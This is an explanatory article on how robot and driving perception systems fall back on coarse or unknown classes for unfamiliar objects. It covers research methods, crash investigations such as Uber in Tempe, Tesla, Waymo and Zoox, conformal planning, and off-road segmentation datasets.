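The software chooses the class with the smallest expected distance from the true one, counted in steps along the tree. To find it, the software moves down into a branch as long as that branch holds more than half of the total probability. Vehicle holds 0.68, so the software goes down one level. Car holds only 0.68 × 0.17, or 0.11, so the final answer stays at "vehicle".

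The formula is weaker at the root. All listed classes lie below it, so their probabilities always sum to 1 and only the entropy remains. With two branches, the software outputs "object" only if the coarse network's highest probability is below about 77%. The cow, at 80% human, is still reported as "human". ProHOC therefore handles an unfamiliar type of truck better than an object that fits none of its coarse classes.

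Wallin and colleagues report that ProHOC outperformed earlier methods on aircraft, plant and animal species, and everyday objects from ImageNet. These were tests of image classification, in which the software doesn't have to find the object first.

### Tests on detectors

Two projects at the Technical University of Munich each tried to build a single system that finds unknown objects and assigns them to coarse classes. *Beyond Flat Unknown Labels in Open-World Object Detection* (Zhang, Lu and Betz, 2025) presents one of these, a detector called BOUND. In image regions without a labelled object, BOUND's training penalises only the scores for fine classes, so an unlabelled tractor doesn't teach the detector to lower its score for "vehicle".

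BOUND also multiplies a fine class's score by its parent's score raised to a power, which it learns for each class. If "bird" scores 0.5 and "sparrow" 0.8, a power of 1 lowers the sparrow score to 0.40, while a power of 0.2 lowers it only to 0.70. Zhang and colleagues expect a high power to suit sparrows, which look like typical birds, and a low power to suit penguins.

In the first stage of a benchmark with COCO's 80 classes, BOUND found 20.9% of the unknown objects and placed 29.9% of those under the correct parent class, or about 6% of all the unknown objects. On a second version of the benchmark, which introduces related classes together, it correctly placed only about 5% of the unknown objects it found. In that version, a detector may not have been trained on any food, for example, when it first encounters an unknown food item.

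Random splits avoid this problem. Zhang and colleagues trained BOUND on a random two-thirds of the about 1,200 classes in the LVIS collection. Of the unknown objects it found, BOUND correctly placed 79.5% in a tree with three levels but 38.1% in one with five, so broad groups were much easier to get right than narrow ones.

This measure, called hierarchy accuracy, can be misleading because it leaves out objects the detector missed. When the team removed the learned link between parent and child, hierarchy accuracy in the first stage rose from 29.9% to 31.5%, while recall fell from 20.9% to 19.6%. They attribute the rise in accuracy to the objects it still detected, which looked more like listed classes and so were easier to place.

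NEST, the later system, represents each coarse class as a region in the space of image features. It describes every known class by an average and a spread, then builds "animal" from the known animals with extra room around each:

*p*(*z* | animal) = average over known animals of *N*(*z*; *μ*, *v* + *Δ*)

*N* is the normal distribution, *μ* and *v* are a class's average and variance, and *Δ* is the extra room. Suppose a single feature averages 0 for dogs and 4 for giraffes, each with a variance of 1, and a zebra scores 2. The density at the zebra is 0.05 without extra room and 0.12 with a *Δ* of 3, so "animal" fits the zebra more than twice as well with the extra room.

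NEST learns how much room to leave by hiding known classes during training. For example, it removes giraffe from the tree and rewards the network for placing giraffes in an "animal" region built from dogs alone. It also sometimes hides the whole animal branch, so the correct answer for a giraffe becomes "object".

The team compared NEST with four older methods on the unknown objects their own detector had found. They divided COCO's classes at random into four groups of 20 and taught the detector one group at a time. The coarse classes were COCO's 12 categories, such as vehicle, animal and furniture. The table shows how often each method gave the most specific correct answer available. The last column also includes the objects the detector missed.

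| Method | 20 known classes | 40 known classes | 60 known classes | 60 known, missed objects included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical novelty detection | 56% | 37% | 33% | 18% |
| ProHOC | 59% | 27% | 18% | 10% |
| Linderman and colleagues | 65% | 35% | 45% | 24% |
| Deng and colleagues | 62% | 30% | 38% | 21% |
| NEST | 65% | 37% | 50% | 27% |

The first column shows the best results, but they are the least informative. With only 20 known classes, many coarse classes had too few known members for any method to learn them, so "object" was the right answer for about half of the unknown objects. A version of NEST that answered "object" almost every time scored 48%.

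With 60 known classes, "object" was never the correct label, but ProHOC still assigned it to most objects. This is probably because ProHOC enters a branch only if that branch has more than half of the probability, which is less likely with 12 branches than with two. The rule from *Hedging Your Bets* rarely assigned "object" but often assigned the wrong category, and in one picture it placed a bus under "accessory".

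The comparison may be unfair to ProHOC, which was designed to train a separate image network for each level. In this comparison, all the methods used features from the same finished detector. Zhang and colleagues' method beats Linderman's older one by only 4 points in the hardest test, and both fail on at least half of the objects.

NEST uses a coarse class only if at least two of its branches contain known classes, because otherwise it can't distinguish "animal" from, say, "dog". So for a robot to report a kangaroo as "animal", its developer must put several other animals on the list and train the robot on them.

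### A fallback for road objects

*Open-World Hierarchical Perception* (2026), by F. Schaller, applies the idea to objects on the road. Its method, HOWC, requires no new training. It uses a standard YOLO detector for known objects and CLIP, which compares pictures with words, to spread probability over a tree of classes. The project page on AlphaNeural gives vehicle, living being and static object as the coarsest classes HOWC can report. If neither these nor any more specific class is probable enough, it reports "unknown obstacle", never just "object".

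In one of the page's examples, YOLO labels a distant truck "car" with a confidence of 0.33, and HOWC changes this to "vehicle". In another, YOLO labels something on a rural road "person" with a confidence of 0.72. HOWC reports an unknown obstacle because the probability is divided among all three coarse classes. HOWC reports a deer as "living being".

In a small test, Schaller removed seven COCO classes from the tree and classified 235 image crops of objects from those classes. HOWC gave the right coarse class for 26% of them and "unknown" for 69%. It reportedly never gave a confident wrong label, while the flat classifier always did. The flat classifier's result follows from the test's design, because the right label wasn't among its options.

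Even with zero errors in 235 independent crops, the true error rate could be a little over 1%, and crops from seven classes are weak evidence about other kinds of object. The crops also came from human annotators, so the test doesn't include objects that the detector would have missed. The page also gives two different figures for the share of objects that HOWC handled safely, 94% in its table and 100% in the text.

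On known objects, HOWC gave no answer about 24% of the time and made no mistakes between coarse classes. The flat classifier put about 53% in the wrong branch, a result so poor that a well-trained detector would be a more useful comparison. HOWC may well abstain often enough to avoid serious mistakes, but it returned "unknown" 69% of the time, so it rarely gives the planner the coarse class it is meant to provide.

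### Which coarse classes should the tree have?

The coarse answer depends on where the developer places each class in the tree. Suppose the network scores a person pushing a bicycle as pedestrian 0.45, cyclist 0.45 and car 0.10. If cyclist is under "human", the coarse answer is "human" with 0.90. If cyclist is under "vehicle", then "vehicle" gets 0.55 and "human" 0.45, so a person on foot may be reported as a vehicle.

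One solution is to make cyclist a child of both human and vehicle. Human then gets 0.90 and vehicle 0.55. These can add up to more than 1 because a cyclist counts as both. Deng and colleagues' hierarchy allows this, but ProHOC and NEST require a tree in which each class has one parent.

Another solution is to label the person and the machine separately. *LynxScenes* (2026), a dataset for outdoor robots with legs and wheels, has separate classes for bicycle and bicycle rider, and does the same for scooters, motorcycles and tricycles. A detector trained this way could report a pedestrian and a bicycle side by side. The planner then has to detect that the two are moving together, or it may treat the bicycle as parked.

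A rider on a horse is harder to put in a coarse class. COCO has classes for person and horse, so a detector may draw a separate box around each. The class "living being" fits both, but it is broad enough to also cover a toddler or a sleeping dog. The driving dataset *CASCADE* (2026) sorts road users into vehicle, pedestrian, animal and other, and none of the first three fits the pair well. On a road, the pair usually moves like a slow vehicle, but the horse may occasionally take fright and bolt.

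These cases are awkward because a network groups objects by appearance, while planning requires grouping them by behaviour. Wallin and colleagues rearranged the ImageNet tree for their tests because it grouped objects partly by concept, placing computer keyboards nine steps away from laptops, for example. Yet in their own motivating example, a penny-farthing should be grouped by behaviour, as a slow-moving vehicle along with mopeds and electric scooters, because a driving system treats them alike.

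Grouping classes by appearance or by speed can lead to different answers from the same probabilities. Suppose a distant two-wheeler gets 0.45 for motorcycle, 0.45 for bicycle and 0.10 for car. A tree based on appearance groups the motorcycle with the bicycle, so "two-wheeler" gets 0.90. A tree based on speed groups the motorcycle with the car, so "fast" gets 0.55 and "slow" gets 0.45. Networks mostly confuse things that look alike, so the software has to fall back on "object" more often when the tree separates lookalikes.

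Mori, Brown and Peters (2023) derive their first categories from how the law requires a vehicle to behave towards different road users, then refine them by considering collision safety. The planner can use the resulting classes, though some may be hard for a network to distinguish.

The software could recognise objects with a tree of classes based on looks and keep a separate table of how each class may behave. For "two-wheeler", the table could combine the top speed of a motorcycle with the sudden swerves of a bicycle. This combination is more cautious than using either class alone, but it still rules out much of the behaviour that "unknown" would allow.

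*VOLA* (2026) goes further by replacing class names with properties that matter for driving. It predicts these properties at each place in the image with a vision-language model, which is trained on images and text together. A planner doesn't need a table that assigns a penalty to every rare class. The model learned to predict the properties in CARLA, a driving simulator, and *VOLA* reports that this carried over to real scenes and to obstacles outside the training classes. Developers still have to choose the list of properties in advance, but a short list can describe many kinds of object.

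Little test data exists for deciding when to fall back on a coarse class. *Open-set object detection* (2024) introduces OpenImagesRoad, a road benchmark with more than 228,000 images and a full class hierarchy. The benchmark uses the hierarchy to decide what counts as an object but groups all 113 unknown classes under a single "unknown" label, so a detector gets no credit for reporting an unfamiliar vehicle as "vehicle".

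### Is a wrong coarse class worse than "unknown"?

Whether a coarse class is safe for an unlisted object depends on which class the software assigns. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a deer, which a car should wait for, and a construction barrier, which it should drive around. If the software labels the barrier an animal, the car may wait for something that will never move. If it labels the deer a barrier, the car may pass close to an animal that can jump in front of it. If it labels a cow "human", the car would probably still slow down and leave plenty of room.

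A simple model shows when a coarse class is worth reporting. Let *u* be the cost of reporting "unknown" and *w* the cost of a wrong coarse class, compared with a correct one. If the coarse class is right with probability *p*, its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*w*. Reporting it is better when

*p* > 1 − *u*/*w*

If a mistake is ten times as bad as answering "unknown", the robot should use the coarse class only when that class is right more than 90% of the time. If a mistake is only twice as bad, the threshold drops to 50%.

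As a rough illustration, the flat classifier in Schaller's test assigned 37% of the unlisted objects to a fine class in the wrong branch. Replacing each of its labels with the coarse class above would therefore be right for 63% and wrong for 37%. HOWC gave a right answer for 26% and "unknown" for 69%. Leaving aside the few objects that the page doesn't account for, HOWC is better if a wrong coarse class does more than about 1.9 times as much harm as "unknown" (0.69/0.37). That is plausible for a deer reported as a static object, but less so for a cow reported as a human.

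The value of *p* should come from tests on unknown objects, because the network's own probability can be high even when its answer is wrong, as it was for the cow (0.80). In the test with 60 known classes, NEST placed about half of the unknown objects it found in the right category and nearly all the others in a wrong one. At that rate, its answer is better than "unknown" only if a wrong category does less than twice as much harm as answering "unknown".

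A road robot could probably do better than this, because it doesn't need many of the distinctions between NEST's 12 categories. Confusing furniture with kitchenware doesn't matter if both count as static objects. The errors that matter are confusions between things that may move and things that won't, and none of these tests reports them separately.

The effect of labeling an object "unknown" also depends on the robot's planner. A planner that slows down for every unknown object loses time and may brake for a plastic bag. A planner that forecasts motion only for listed classes may treat an unknown animal as stationary, so the label "animal" could be safer even if it is unreliable.

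## How does a wrong or missing class change what the robot does?

A planner can use an object's class to choose a motion forecast, a safe distance and a braking rule. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres a second, and 50 metres ahead an object is crossing the next lane towards the car's path. The object is 3.5 metres from that path and moving at a walking pace of 1.4 metres a second. If the object is classed as "pedestrian", the planner can predict that it will keep moving at that pace and reach the same spot as the car in 2.5 seconds. If it is classed as "vehicle", the planner may predict that it will follow its lane. If it is classed as "unknown" and the planner treats unknown objects as stationary, the planner will predict that the object stays still. The car brakes only when the class is "pedestrian", although the sensor data is the same in all three cases.

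Safe distances can depend on class too. *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (Sundarsingh, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that must stay 1 metre from trees and 3 metres from cars. If the robot mistakes a car for a tree, it can pass 2 metres too close to the car while still following its rules.

City Safety, the automatic braking system in Volvo's 2017 XC90, had different limits for different classes. It could reduce the car's speed by up to 30 mph for a cyclist and 28 mph for a pedestrian. These figures come from the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report on a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. The car in that crash was an XC90, but Uber had replaced Volvo's rules with its own.

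### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a woman was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. An Uber test car approached at about 45 mph, with the company's software driving and an operator in the driver's seat. It hit her at 39 mph and killed her.

The software sorted objects into vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists and "other", which meant unknown. It predicted an object's path from its tracking history, a record of where the software had already detected it, and from a goal that depended on its class. The software usually gave a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of following that lane, and could give a bicycle the same goal. It gave an "other" object no goal, treated it as static, and ignored it as a possible obstacle unless it was directly in the car's path.

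Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using its tracking history. When an object changed from "vehicle" to "other", the software therefore assigned it no goal and ignored any movement before the change.

The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The table shows how it then classified her and where it expected her to go.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Forecast |
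|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (radar) | none; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | other (lidar) | static |
| 4.2 | vehicle | static |
| 3.9 | vehicle | moving along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | vehicle and other, alternating | static after each change, otherwise along the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | static |
| 2.5 | bicycle | moving along the left lane |
| 1.5 | other | static, partly in the car's path |
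| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane and fully in its path |

She was walking from left to right across the car's path, but none of these forecasts showed her crossing the road. At 1.5 seconds, the software planned to steer round her on the right, the side she was walking towards. By 1.2 seconds that plan no longer worked, and the software classified the situation as an emergency.

The software then did not brake for one second, a delay Uber called action suppression. Uber had added the delay to keep false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the software didn't alert the operator when it began. When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the software sounded an alert and started a plan to slow down gradually. The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman.

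### When the car had to start braking

Uber had limited the software's braking to 7 m/s². It had also limited how quickly the braking could build up, to 5 m/s³, so full braking took 7/5 = 1.4 seconds to reach. From 44.5 mph, which is 19.9 metres a second, a stop within these limits has two stages:

- While the braking builds up, the car travels 19.9 × 1.4 − 5 × 1.4³/6 = 25.6 metres and slows to 15.0 metres a second.
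- At full braking, it travels another 15.0²/(2 × 7) = 16.1 metres.

The total is about 42 metres, which a car at a steady 44.5 mph covers in 2.1 seconds. The software therefore had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact to stop short of the woman. It recognised the emergency 0.9 seconds too late, when the car was about 22 metres away, based on its recorded speeds.

Uber's definition of an emergency made a late forecast more dangerous. An emergency was any situation that needed harder braking, or a faster build-up of braking, than the two limits allowed. The software could stop in time if it recognised a hazard just before the 2.1-second point, but if it recognised the hazard just after, it waited a second and then, if it still couldn't avoid the collision within the limits, only slowed gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard only to make a crash less severe.

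The car might have avoided the woman just by slowing down, which could have given her time to walk clear. Volvo simulated how City Safety would have responded to 20 variations of her movement. The system braked 1.4 seconds before the original impact, avoided her in 17 cases and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked ideally, so these results are probably optimistic. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, ran a standard XC90 towards a moving dummy with a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot before hitting it.

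Volvo's system braked only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency, so much of the difference in outcome came from what each system did next. If Uber's software had braked at once within its own limits, the car would still have hit the woman at about 35 mph, calculated from the recorded speeds. If braking had been allowed to build up at 20 m/s³, the limit Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph.

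### Would the right class have been enough?

The woman was a pedestrian, a class on Uber's list, so the software misclassified a known kind of object. A person pushing a bicycle has an outline partly like a cyclist's, which may explain the label "bicycle", but the NTSB did not establish why the software assigned each class. In one passage, the NTSB attributes the missing pedestrian label to her crossing away from a crosswalk, but it does not explain how her location affected the label.

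A correct label might not have saved her either. The software didn't assign an explicit goal to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. It could still predict from their measured velocity that they would cross, but only if it detected them continually and kept classifying them as pedestrians. If it had labelled her a pedestrian in one frame and something else in the others, it would have had no tracking history on which to base that prediction.

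Uber could have foreseen the problem. Its test cars had travelled that route about 50,000 times. Its operators told investigators that they met people crossing between junctions, and its training course had prepared them for such crossings.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed. It also added crossing the road outside a crosswalk as a possible goal for pedestrians. It removed the one-second delay and allowed maximum braking even when a crash was unavoidable. Volvo's own braking system now stayed on while Uber's software was driving.

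Once it knew what had gone wrong, Uber ran its own simulation of the crash with its software from September 2018. The new version classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact, forecast that she would cross, and braked early enough to avoid her. This result doesn't show how much the retained history helped, because the new software also recognised her correctly.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's distraction. She had been streaming a television programme on her phone and looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. An attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see the pedestrian and react. The NTSB also criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators too little and doing too little to prevent complacency. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each test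 car from two to one. Other contributing factors were Arizona's weak oversight of testing and the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

The investigators had the recorded labels, paths and design rules, so the effect of the classes on the forecasts is well established. It is much less certain whether a better class list alone would have prevented the death.

### Mountain View

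Five days later, a Tesla Model X left its lane on a motorway in Mountain View, California, and hit a crash attenuator, a device that cushions the end of a concrete barrier. The car was travelling at about 71 mph, and the driver died. Its automatic braking didn't react. The attenuator may have been missing from the class list, but that might not be the whole explanation for the crash.

According to NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), the crash began when Tesla's Autopilot steered left into the paved wedge between the motorway and an exit lane, about 5.9 seconds before impact. Autopilot follows lane markings, and those at the exit were worn. Two seconds after that turn, it no longer detected a car ahead, so it accelerated from 62 mph towards the driver's chosen speed of 75 mph. The driver didn't steer or brake, most likely because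 he was playing a game on his phone.

The collision warning and automatic braking were separate from Autopilot. The NTSB found that Tesla had not designed them to detect a crash attenuator. They were designed to detect vehicles, and the US regulator's tests used only vehicle-shaped targets. The car's speed was also a problem, because the systems weren't designed to work consistently above 50 mph and the regulator tested them only up to 45 mph.

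Either limit could explain why the car didn't brake. It might not have braked for a parked car in the same place either. Tesla's manual warned that when driving over 50 mph, its cruise control might not brake for a stationary vehicle, especially if the vehicle in front had just moved out of the way. The NTSB's account doesn't establish whether the software failed to detect the attenuator or detected something and rejected it.

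The NTSB compared this crash with three others involving Autopilot. In Delray Beach, Florida, in 2019, a Tesla travelling at 68 mph hit a lorry crossing the road, and its software hadn't classified the lorry as a hazard. Almost any list of vehicle classes would include lorries, but the Tesla approached this one from the side, and the designers had tested the system on other vehicle shapes. Including a class on the list therefore doesn't guarantee that the system will brake for every object of that class.

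In June 2018, Tesla added a response that needed no object class. The software used the camera to find the end of the drivable space ahead, then sounded a warning and applied maximum braking as the car approached it. The warning could sound up to 2.5 seconds ahead. A car at 71 mph travels 79 metres in that time and needs about 57 metres to stop when braking at 0.9 *g* on a dry road. A warning one second later would leave too little room to stop. Tesla intended the feature mainly to alert the driver and reduce the force of a crash, and the NTSB did not determine whether it would have detected the attenuator.

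### The towed pickup

On 11 December 2023, a driverless Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that was being towed. The pickup faced backwards and was angled across a traffic lane and the central turning lane. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt.

Waymo explains in *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) that its software wrongly predicted how the pickup would move because the pickup and the tow truck persistently pointed in different directions. Waymo began installing a fix nine days after the collisions and finished on 12 January 2024. The recall covered as many as 444 vehicles, according to KERO's *Waymo issues recall after two self driving cars hit the same truck*.

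The software may well have labelled the pickup "vehicle" correctly, and Waymo doesn't suggest otherwise. It may then have applied a forecast that suits vehicles moving under their own power, which normally move along the line of their wheels. If a towed pickup sits at 15 degrees to its direction of travel and moves at 10 metres a second, a forecast along its own axis is wrong by about 7.8 metres sideways, or roughly two lanes, after three seconds.

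This explanation is an inference, because Waymo hasn't published the forecasting method. If it is right, the software was missing the information that one vehicle was pulling the other. A "towed vehicle" class could supply this, but so could a tracker that gave more weight to the pickup's measured movement than to the direction it faced. A longer list of object types would therefore not have been the obvious remedy.

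The second collision also shows a risk of using the same software across a fleet. The two cars made the same error within minutes of each other, whereas two human drivers might have judged the pickup differently.

### Heavy smoke

A car can also meet something that isn't a distinct object, such as smoke. On 20 June 2026, an empty robotaxi from Zoox, Amazon's self-driving company, drove into a fire scene hidden by heavy smoke. It braked hard while trying to steer away, then stopped. Zoox described the event in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), which it submitted to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The recall covered all 105 vehicles running the software, which sometimes failed to detect and respond to heavy smoke.

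Zoox left the form's cause section blank. In the NHTSA filing, it described the update as improving an existing ability to detect smoke. But in a statement that Quartz (2026) reproduced, Zoox said the update improved the detection of emergency scenes by *adding* the ability to detect heavy smoke. So it isn't clear whether smoke had a class before the crash-free incident that led to the recall.

Even a missing smoke class might be only part of the explanation. The smoke hid the scene, so it could have kept the car from detecting fire engines and people, both of which were on its list of classes. In that case, a smoke label would help mainly by indicating to the planner that visibility was too poor to continue.

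The firefighters had not yet closed the road with cones, so the car did not drive through a marked closure. A car that recognises cones or a police officer's signal but doesn't obey them has a different fault, because its classes are correct. Such failures may be common. Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) quotes the head of the US regulator on a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other emergency workers.

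### Keeping the track when the class changes

The simplest lesson from the Tempe crash is to store an object's movement separately from its class, so that the planner can keep forecasting from the object's speed and direction while its class is uncertain. Apollo's tracker already matches boxes without using class, so a change of label doesn't by itself end the track.

A tracker estimates speed more accurately when it has a longer history of positions, because each measurement is noisy. If each position has a typical error of 10 centimetres, a speed calculated from two positions a tenth of a second apart has an error of about 1.4 metres a second, as large as a normal walking speed. If the positions are a full second apart, the error falls to 0.14 metres a second. A tracker that restarts whenever the object's assigned class changes keeps going back to the less accurate estimates, and it can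 easily mistake a walking person for a stationary one.

Keeping an object's history when its class changes can cause errors, because the change sometimes means that the tracker has switched objects. If a cyclist passes behind a parked van, the tracker may attach the cyclist's earlier positions to the van and forecast that the van will pull out. The planner may then brake unnecessarily. A developer could reduce this risk by comparing size and position before joining the two tracks, rather than relying on class alone.

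Movement also can't replace class for an object that is standing still, such as a pedestrian waiting at the kerb.

### Slowing, stopping and asking for help

A robot that doesn't know how an object will behave can slow down. When Uber resumed testing, it reduced its top speed from 45 to 25 mph. With the new limit of 20 m/s³ on how quickly braking builds up, and the same maximum braking, the car stops in about 32 metres from 44.5 mph and 11 metres from 25 mph. At 25 mph, it also takes nearly twice as long to cover the same distance.

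Slowing for every unknown object would delay the car much more. If the planner assumes that an unknown object 3.5 metres from its path might be a kangaroo able to move at 10 metres a second, the animal could reach the path in 0.35 seconds. Even at 25 mph, the car travels nearly 4 metres in that time. It could not allow for this at any useful road speed, so it would have to crawl past every wheelie bin. A planner therefore needs to limit what it assumes an unknown object may do, which is one reason a coarse class such as "static object" is useful when it is reliable.

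Braking can also cause rear-end crashes. Before Tempe, Uber had recorded 37 crashes and incidents with its software driving, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB doesn't report how many of these followed unexpected braking, and rear-end collisions are common in city traffic. Still, Uber's worry about false alarms was reasonable, even though its one-second delay was a dangerous way to deal with them. After removing the delay, Uber reported no increase in false hard braking, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop.

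If slowing isn't enough, the robot needs a fallback manoeuvre, a planned way to reach a safer state when it can't continue normally. The usual one is to stop. Arizona's rules for driverless cars list a complete stop as an example of a low-risk state after a system failure. But stopping can still be dangerous, depending on where the car is. In 2018, Tesla's Autopilot would stop in its current lane if the driver ignored its warnings, which is risky on a fast road. The Zoox car stopped inside an emergency scene, where a stationary vehicle can block firefighters. Pulling over is often safer than stopping in the lane, but the software must find a clear place to go using the same perception that has just proved unreliable.

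A remote worker can help when the car has stopped and has time to wait. At the fire, a Zoox employee guided the robotaxi backwards out of the scene. At Tempe, the software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, too late for a remote worker to look at the images, understand them and respond. A company also has to pay people to stand by, and if its cars request help for every plastic bag, those people may be too busy to answer urgent calls.

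While preparing its update, Zoox also took the simpler step of strengthening its arrangements for keeping cars away from active fires, according to the first version of NHTSA's recall report, dated 8 July. This works for hazards that somebody has already reported, but a car may be the first to reach a new one.

### Planning for every class still plausible

A robot can keep several possible classes for an object instead of acting on its best guess, and choose a path that is safe for all of them. If an object may be a tree or a car, for example, the robot stays 3 metres away. Sundarsingh and colleagues developed a way to decide which classes are still plausible.

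Their robot builds a semantic map, a grid in which each cell has a probability for every class on the list, including free space. These probabilities can be badly wrong, so the method first measures how wrong they get. It uses *D* calibration environments, which are places where the developer knows the true class of every cell. For each environment *i*, it calculates a score:

*s*ᵢ = max (1 − probability that the map gives the true class)

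The maximum covers every cell the robot detects, every map update and every path the robot might take. If the map once gave a real car only a 0.15 probability of being a car, and did no worse anywhere else, the score is 0.85. In practice, the developer can test only a finite number of paths.

The software then sorts the scores from smallest to largest and picks the one at position (*D* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up, as its limit, *ŝ*, where *α* is the failure rate that the developer will accept. With 19 environments and a failure rate of 10%, that is the 18th score. During a mission, the robot keeps every class whose probability is at least 1 − *ŝ*. This technique, called conformal prediction, doesn't require the map's probabilities to be accurate or the developer to know how the sensors make errors.

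Suppose *ŝ* is 0.85, and a cell has probabilities of 0.70 for tree, 0.20 for car and 0.10 for wall. The robot keeps tree and car, because both reach 1 − *ŝ* = 0.15, and plans for a car because a car needs more room than a tree.

This caution can lengthen the path. Suppose the robot's goal is 20 metres straight ahead, and halfway there the direct path runs between two narrow objects, 2.5 metres from each. If both are certainly trees, the robot can go straight through. If both might be cars, the 3-metre rule prevents it from passing between them, and the shortest path around them is about 23 metres.

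If walls block the way round, the robot has no path that satisfies every plausible class. It then switches to exploration and moves to places where new measurements should reduce the doubt, while still keeping its distance from the objects. If "car" falls below 0.15 for both objects, the robot can pass between them. If the doubt remains, it can't get to the other side.

A higher success rate requires more caution. For a 95% success rate with the same 19 environments, the limit is the largest of the 19 scores. If that score is 0.95, the robot must also keep "wall" for the cell in the example. A 99% success rate requires at least 99 calibration environments. One badly mapped cell can give an environment a high score. Sundarsingh and colleagues report that their planner completed more missions successfully than planners that trusted the map or the map's own measure of uncertainty.

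The guarantee is an average over environments like those used for calibration. With a failure rate of 10%, the true classes should stay within the robot's sets throughout the mission in at least 90% of such environments. The method also assumes that objects don't move and that the sensor gets a measurement from every occupied cell within range. It treats cells without measurements as free space, so it offers no protection against a thin post that the sensor misses.

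The guarantee fails for an object outside the list because every set contains only listed classes. No set can contain the true class of a kangaroo, for example. If the robot keeps "tree" and "car" for a sleeping kangaroo, the 3-metre distance may happen to be enough, but nothing in the calibration supports that. If the map gives the animal's cells a high probability of being free space, the robot may keep only "free space" and plan a path through those cells.

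A developer could add an "unknown" class with the largest safety distance and include unfamiliar objects in the calibration environments. The sets could then contain the right answer. But the promised success rate would apply only if the robot later met similar kinds of unknown objects about as often, and if those objects stayed still.

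## Why do fixed class lists fit outdoor terrain badly?

The cars at Tempe and Mountain View crashed on paved roads, which are easier for software to handle than almost any other setting. A road has a surface that can be mapped in advance, a fairly standard set of objects, and rules for how those objects move. Apollo's lidar pipeline can therefore ignore everything outside the mapped road, and a forecast can be based on the assumption that a vehicle will follow its lane.

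A forest track may not be on any map, and its edges move as plants grow and vehicles cut new ruts. The crop in a field can be ankle-high in April and taller than the robot in July, and a tractor turns wherever the row ends. A garden has some paving, but also hoses, toys and hedgehogs. A child may run across it in any direction.

Class lists for outdoor terrain are sometimes still taken from street scenes. The *Cloud-Robotics Lifelong Learning Dataset* from Ianvs, an open-source benchmarking project, contains a set of garden images, but its 30 classes include runway, bus and train.

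### Classes without clear borders

Outdoor robots rely heavily on semantic segmentation, because a detector can't usefully draw a box around mud. Segmentation has to draw a border between classes, but grass often turns into bushes gradually. *RELLIS-3D Dataset* (Jiang, Osteen and colleagues, 2020) reports that unclear borders caused trouble for both the human annotators and the networks. Its images come from a robot that people steered along three unpaved trails in Texas. Two networks that had scored 81% and 75% on the street images in Cityscapes scored 52% and 53% on these trails.

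Those scores are averages of intersection over union (IoU) across the classes, and a vague border lowers IoU even when the error doesn't matter. Suppose an annotator outlines a bush as a square of 100 by 100 pixels, and the network puts the border 5 pixels further out on every side. The IoU is 10,000/12,100, or 83%. For a puddle of 20 by 20 pixels, the same shift gives 400/900, or 44%.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that grass, bushes and trees may not need a perfect outline, but they want sharper borders for water and man-made objects. *Advancing Off-Road Autonomous Driving* (Min, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes the Chinese dataset ORAD-3D, which deals with the problem by adding a label for the transition zone at the edge of the road.

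### One class, several kinds of ground

Short grass on firm soil is easy to drive over, but long grass may hide a rock. The RELLIS-3D dataset has one class for both. Mortimer, Hagmanns and colleagues criticise this class in *The GOOSE Dataset for Perception in Unstructured Environments* (2023) because it covers much of RELLIS-3D, varies widely in appearance and doesn't show where a vehicle can drive. Their own dataset, GOOSE, has 64 classes and separates low grass from high grass.

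Finer classes are harder to recognise. Mortimer and colleagues trained one network, DDRNet, on the 64 classes and again on the 12 broad categories that contain them. The table gives the IoU for some categories and the average IoU of the classes inside each.

| Category | Trained on categories | Trained on classes |
|---|---|---|
| Vegetation | 93% | 50% |
| Terrain | 91% | 72% |
| Vehicle | 91% | 31% |
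| Human | 65% | 34% |
| Water | 9% | 9% |

Falling back on a coarse class helps a lot with vegetation, but "vegetation" includes both moss and tree trunks, so the label is of little use to a planner. Merging classes can't help with water, which has only one class and few examples. Newer networks do better. *GOOSE M2F*, which came third in a 2026 challenge on this dataset, scored 64% on fine classes and 77% on coarse ones, according to its developers' page (2026).

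Even a network that always chose the right class could miss hazards, because a patch correctly labeled "high grass" may hide a rock from both the camera and the lidar.

### Changing ground and rare objects

A dirt track is pale when dry and dark and shiny after rain, and at some point it becomes mud. Dust can turn a green hedge brown, and snow can hide the track altogether. RELLIS-3D contains little of this variation because it comes from a single site with fairly constant light, while GOOSE covers a whole year. In ORAD-3D, 59% of the 57,808 frames show rain, fog or snow, and 23% were taken in darkness. But the full set comes from 145 sequences of about 100 metres each, so there are about 400 frames of each short stretch of ground on average.

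Many of the objects that matter most are rare. In RELLIS-3D, sky, grass, trees and bushes make up 94% of the labelled pixels. The two image networks scored 0% and 3% on logs, and below 1% on water. Jiang and colleagues attribute the low average scores mainly to this imbalance. They also note that the mix of classes is similar across city datasets but varies heavily with location in outdoor terrain. A network trained in a pine forest may therefore have learned class frequencies that don't match a meadow.

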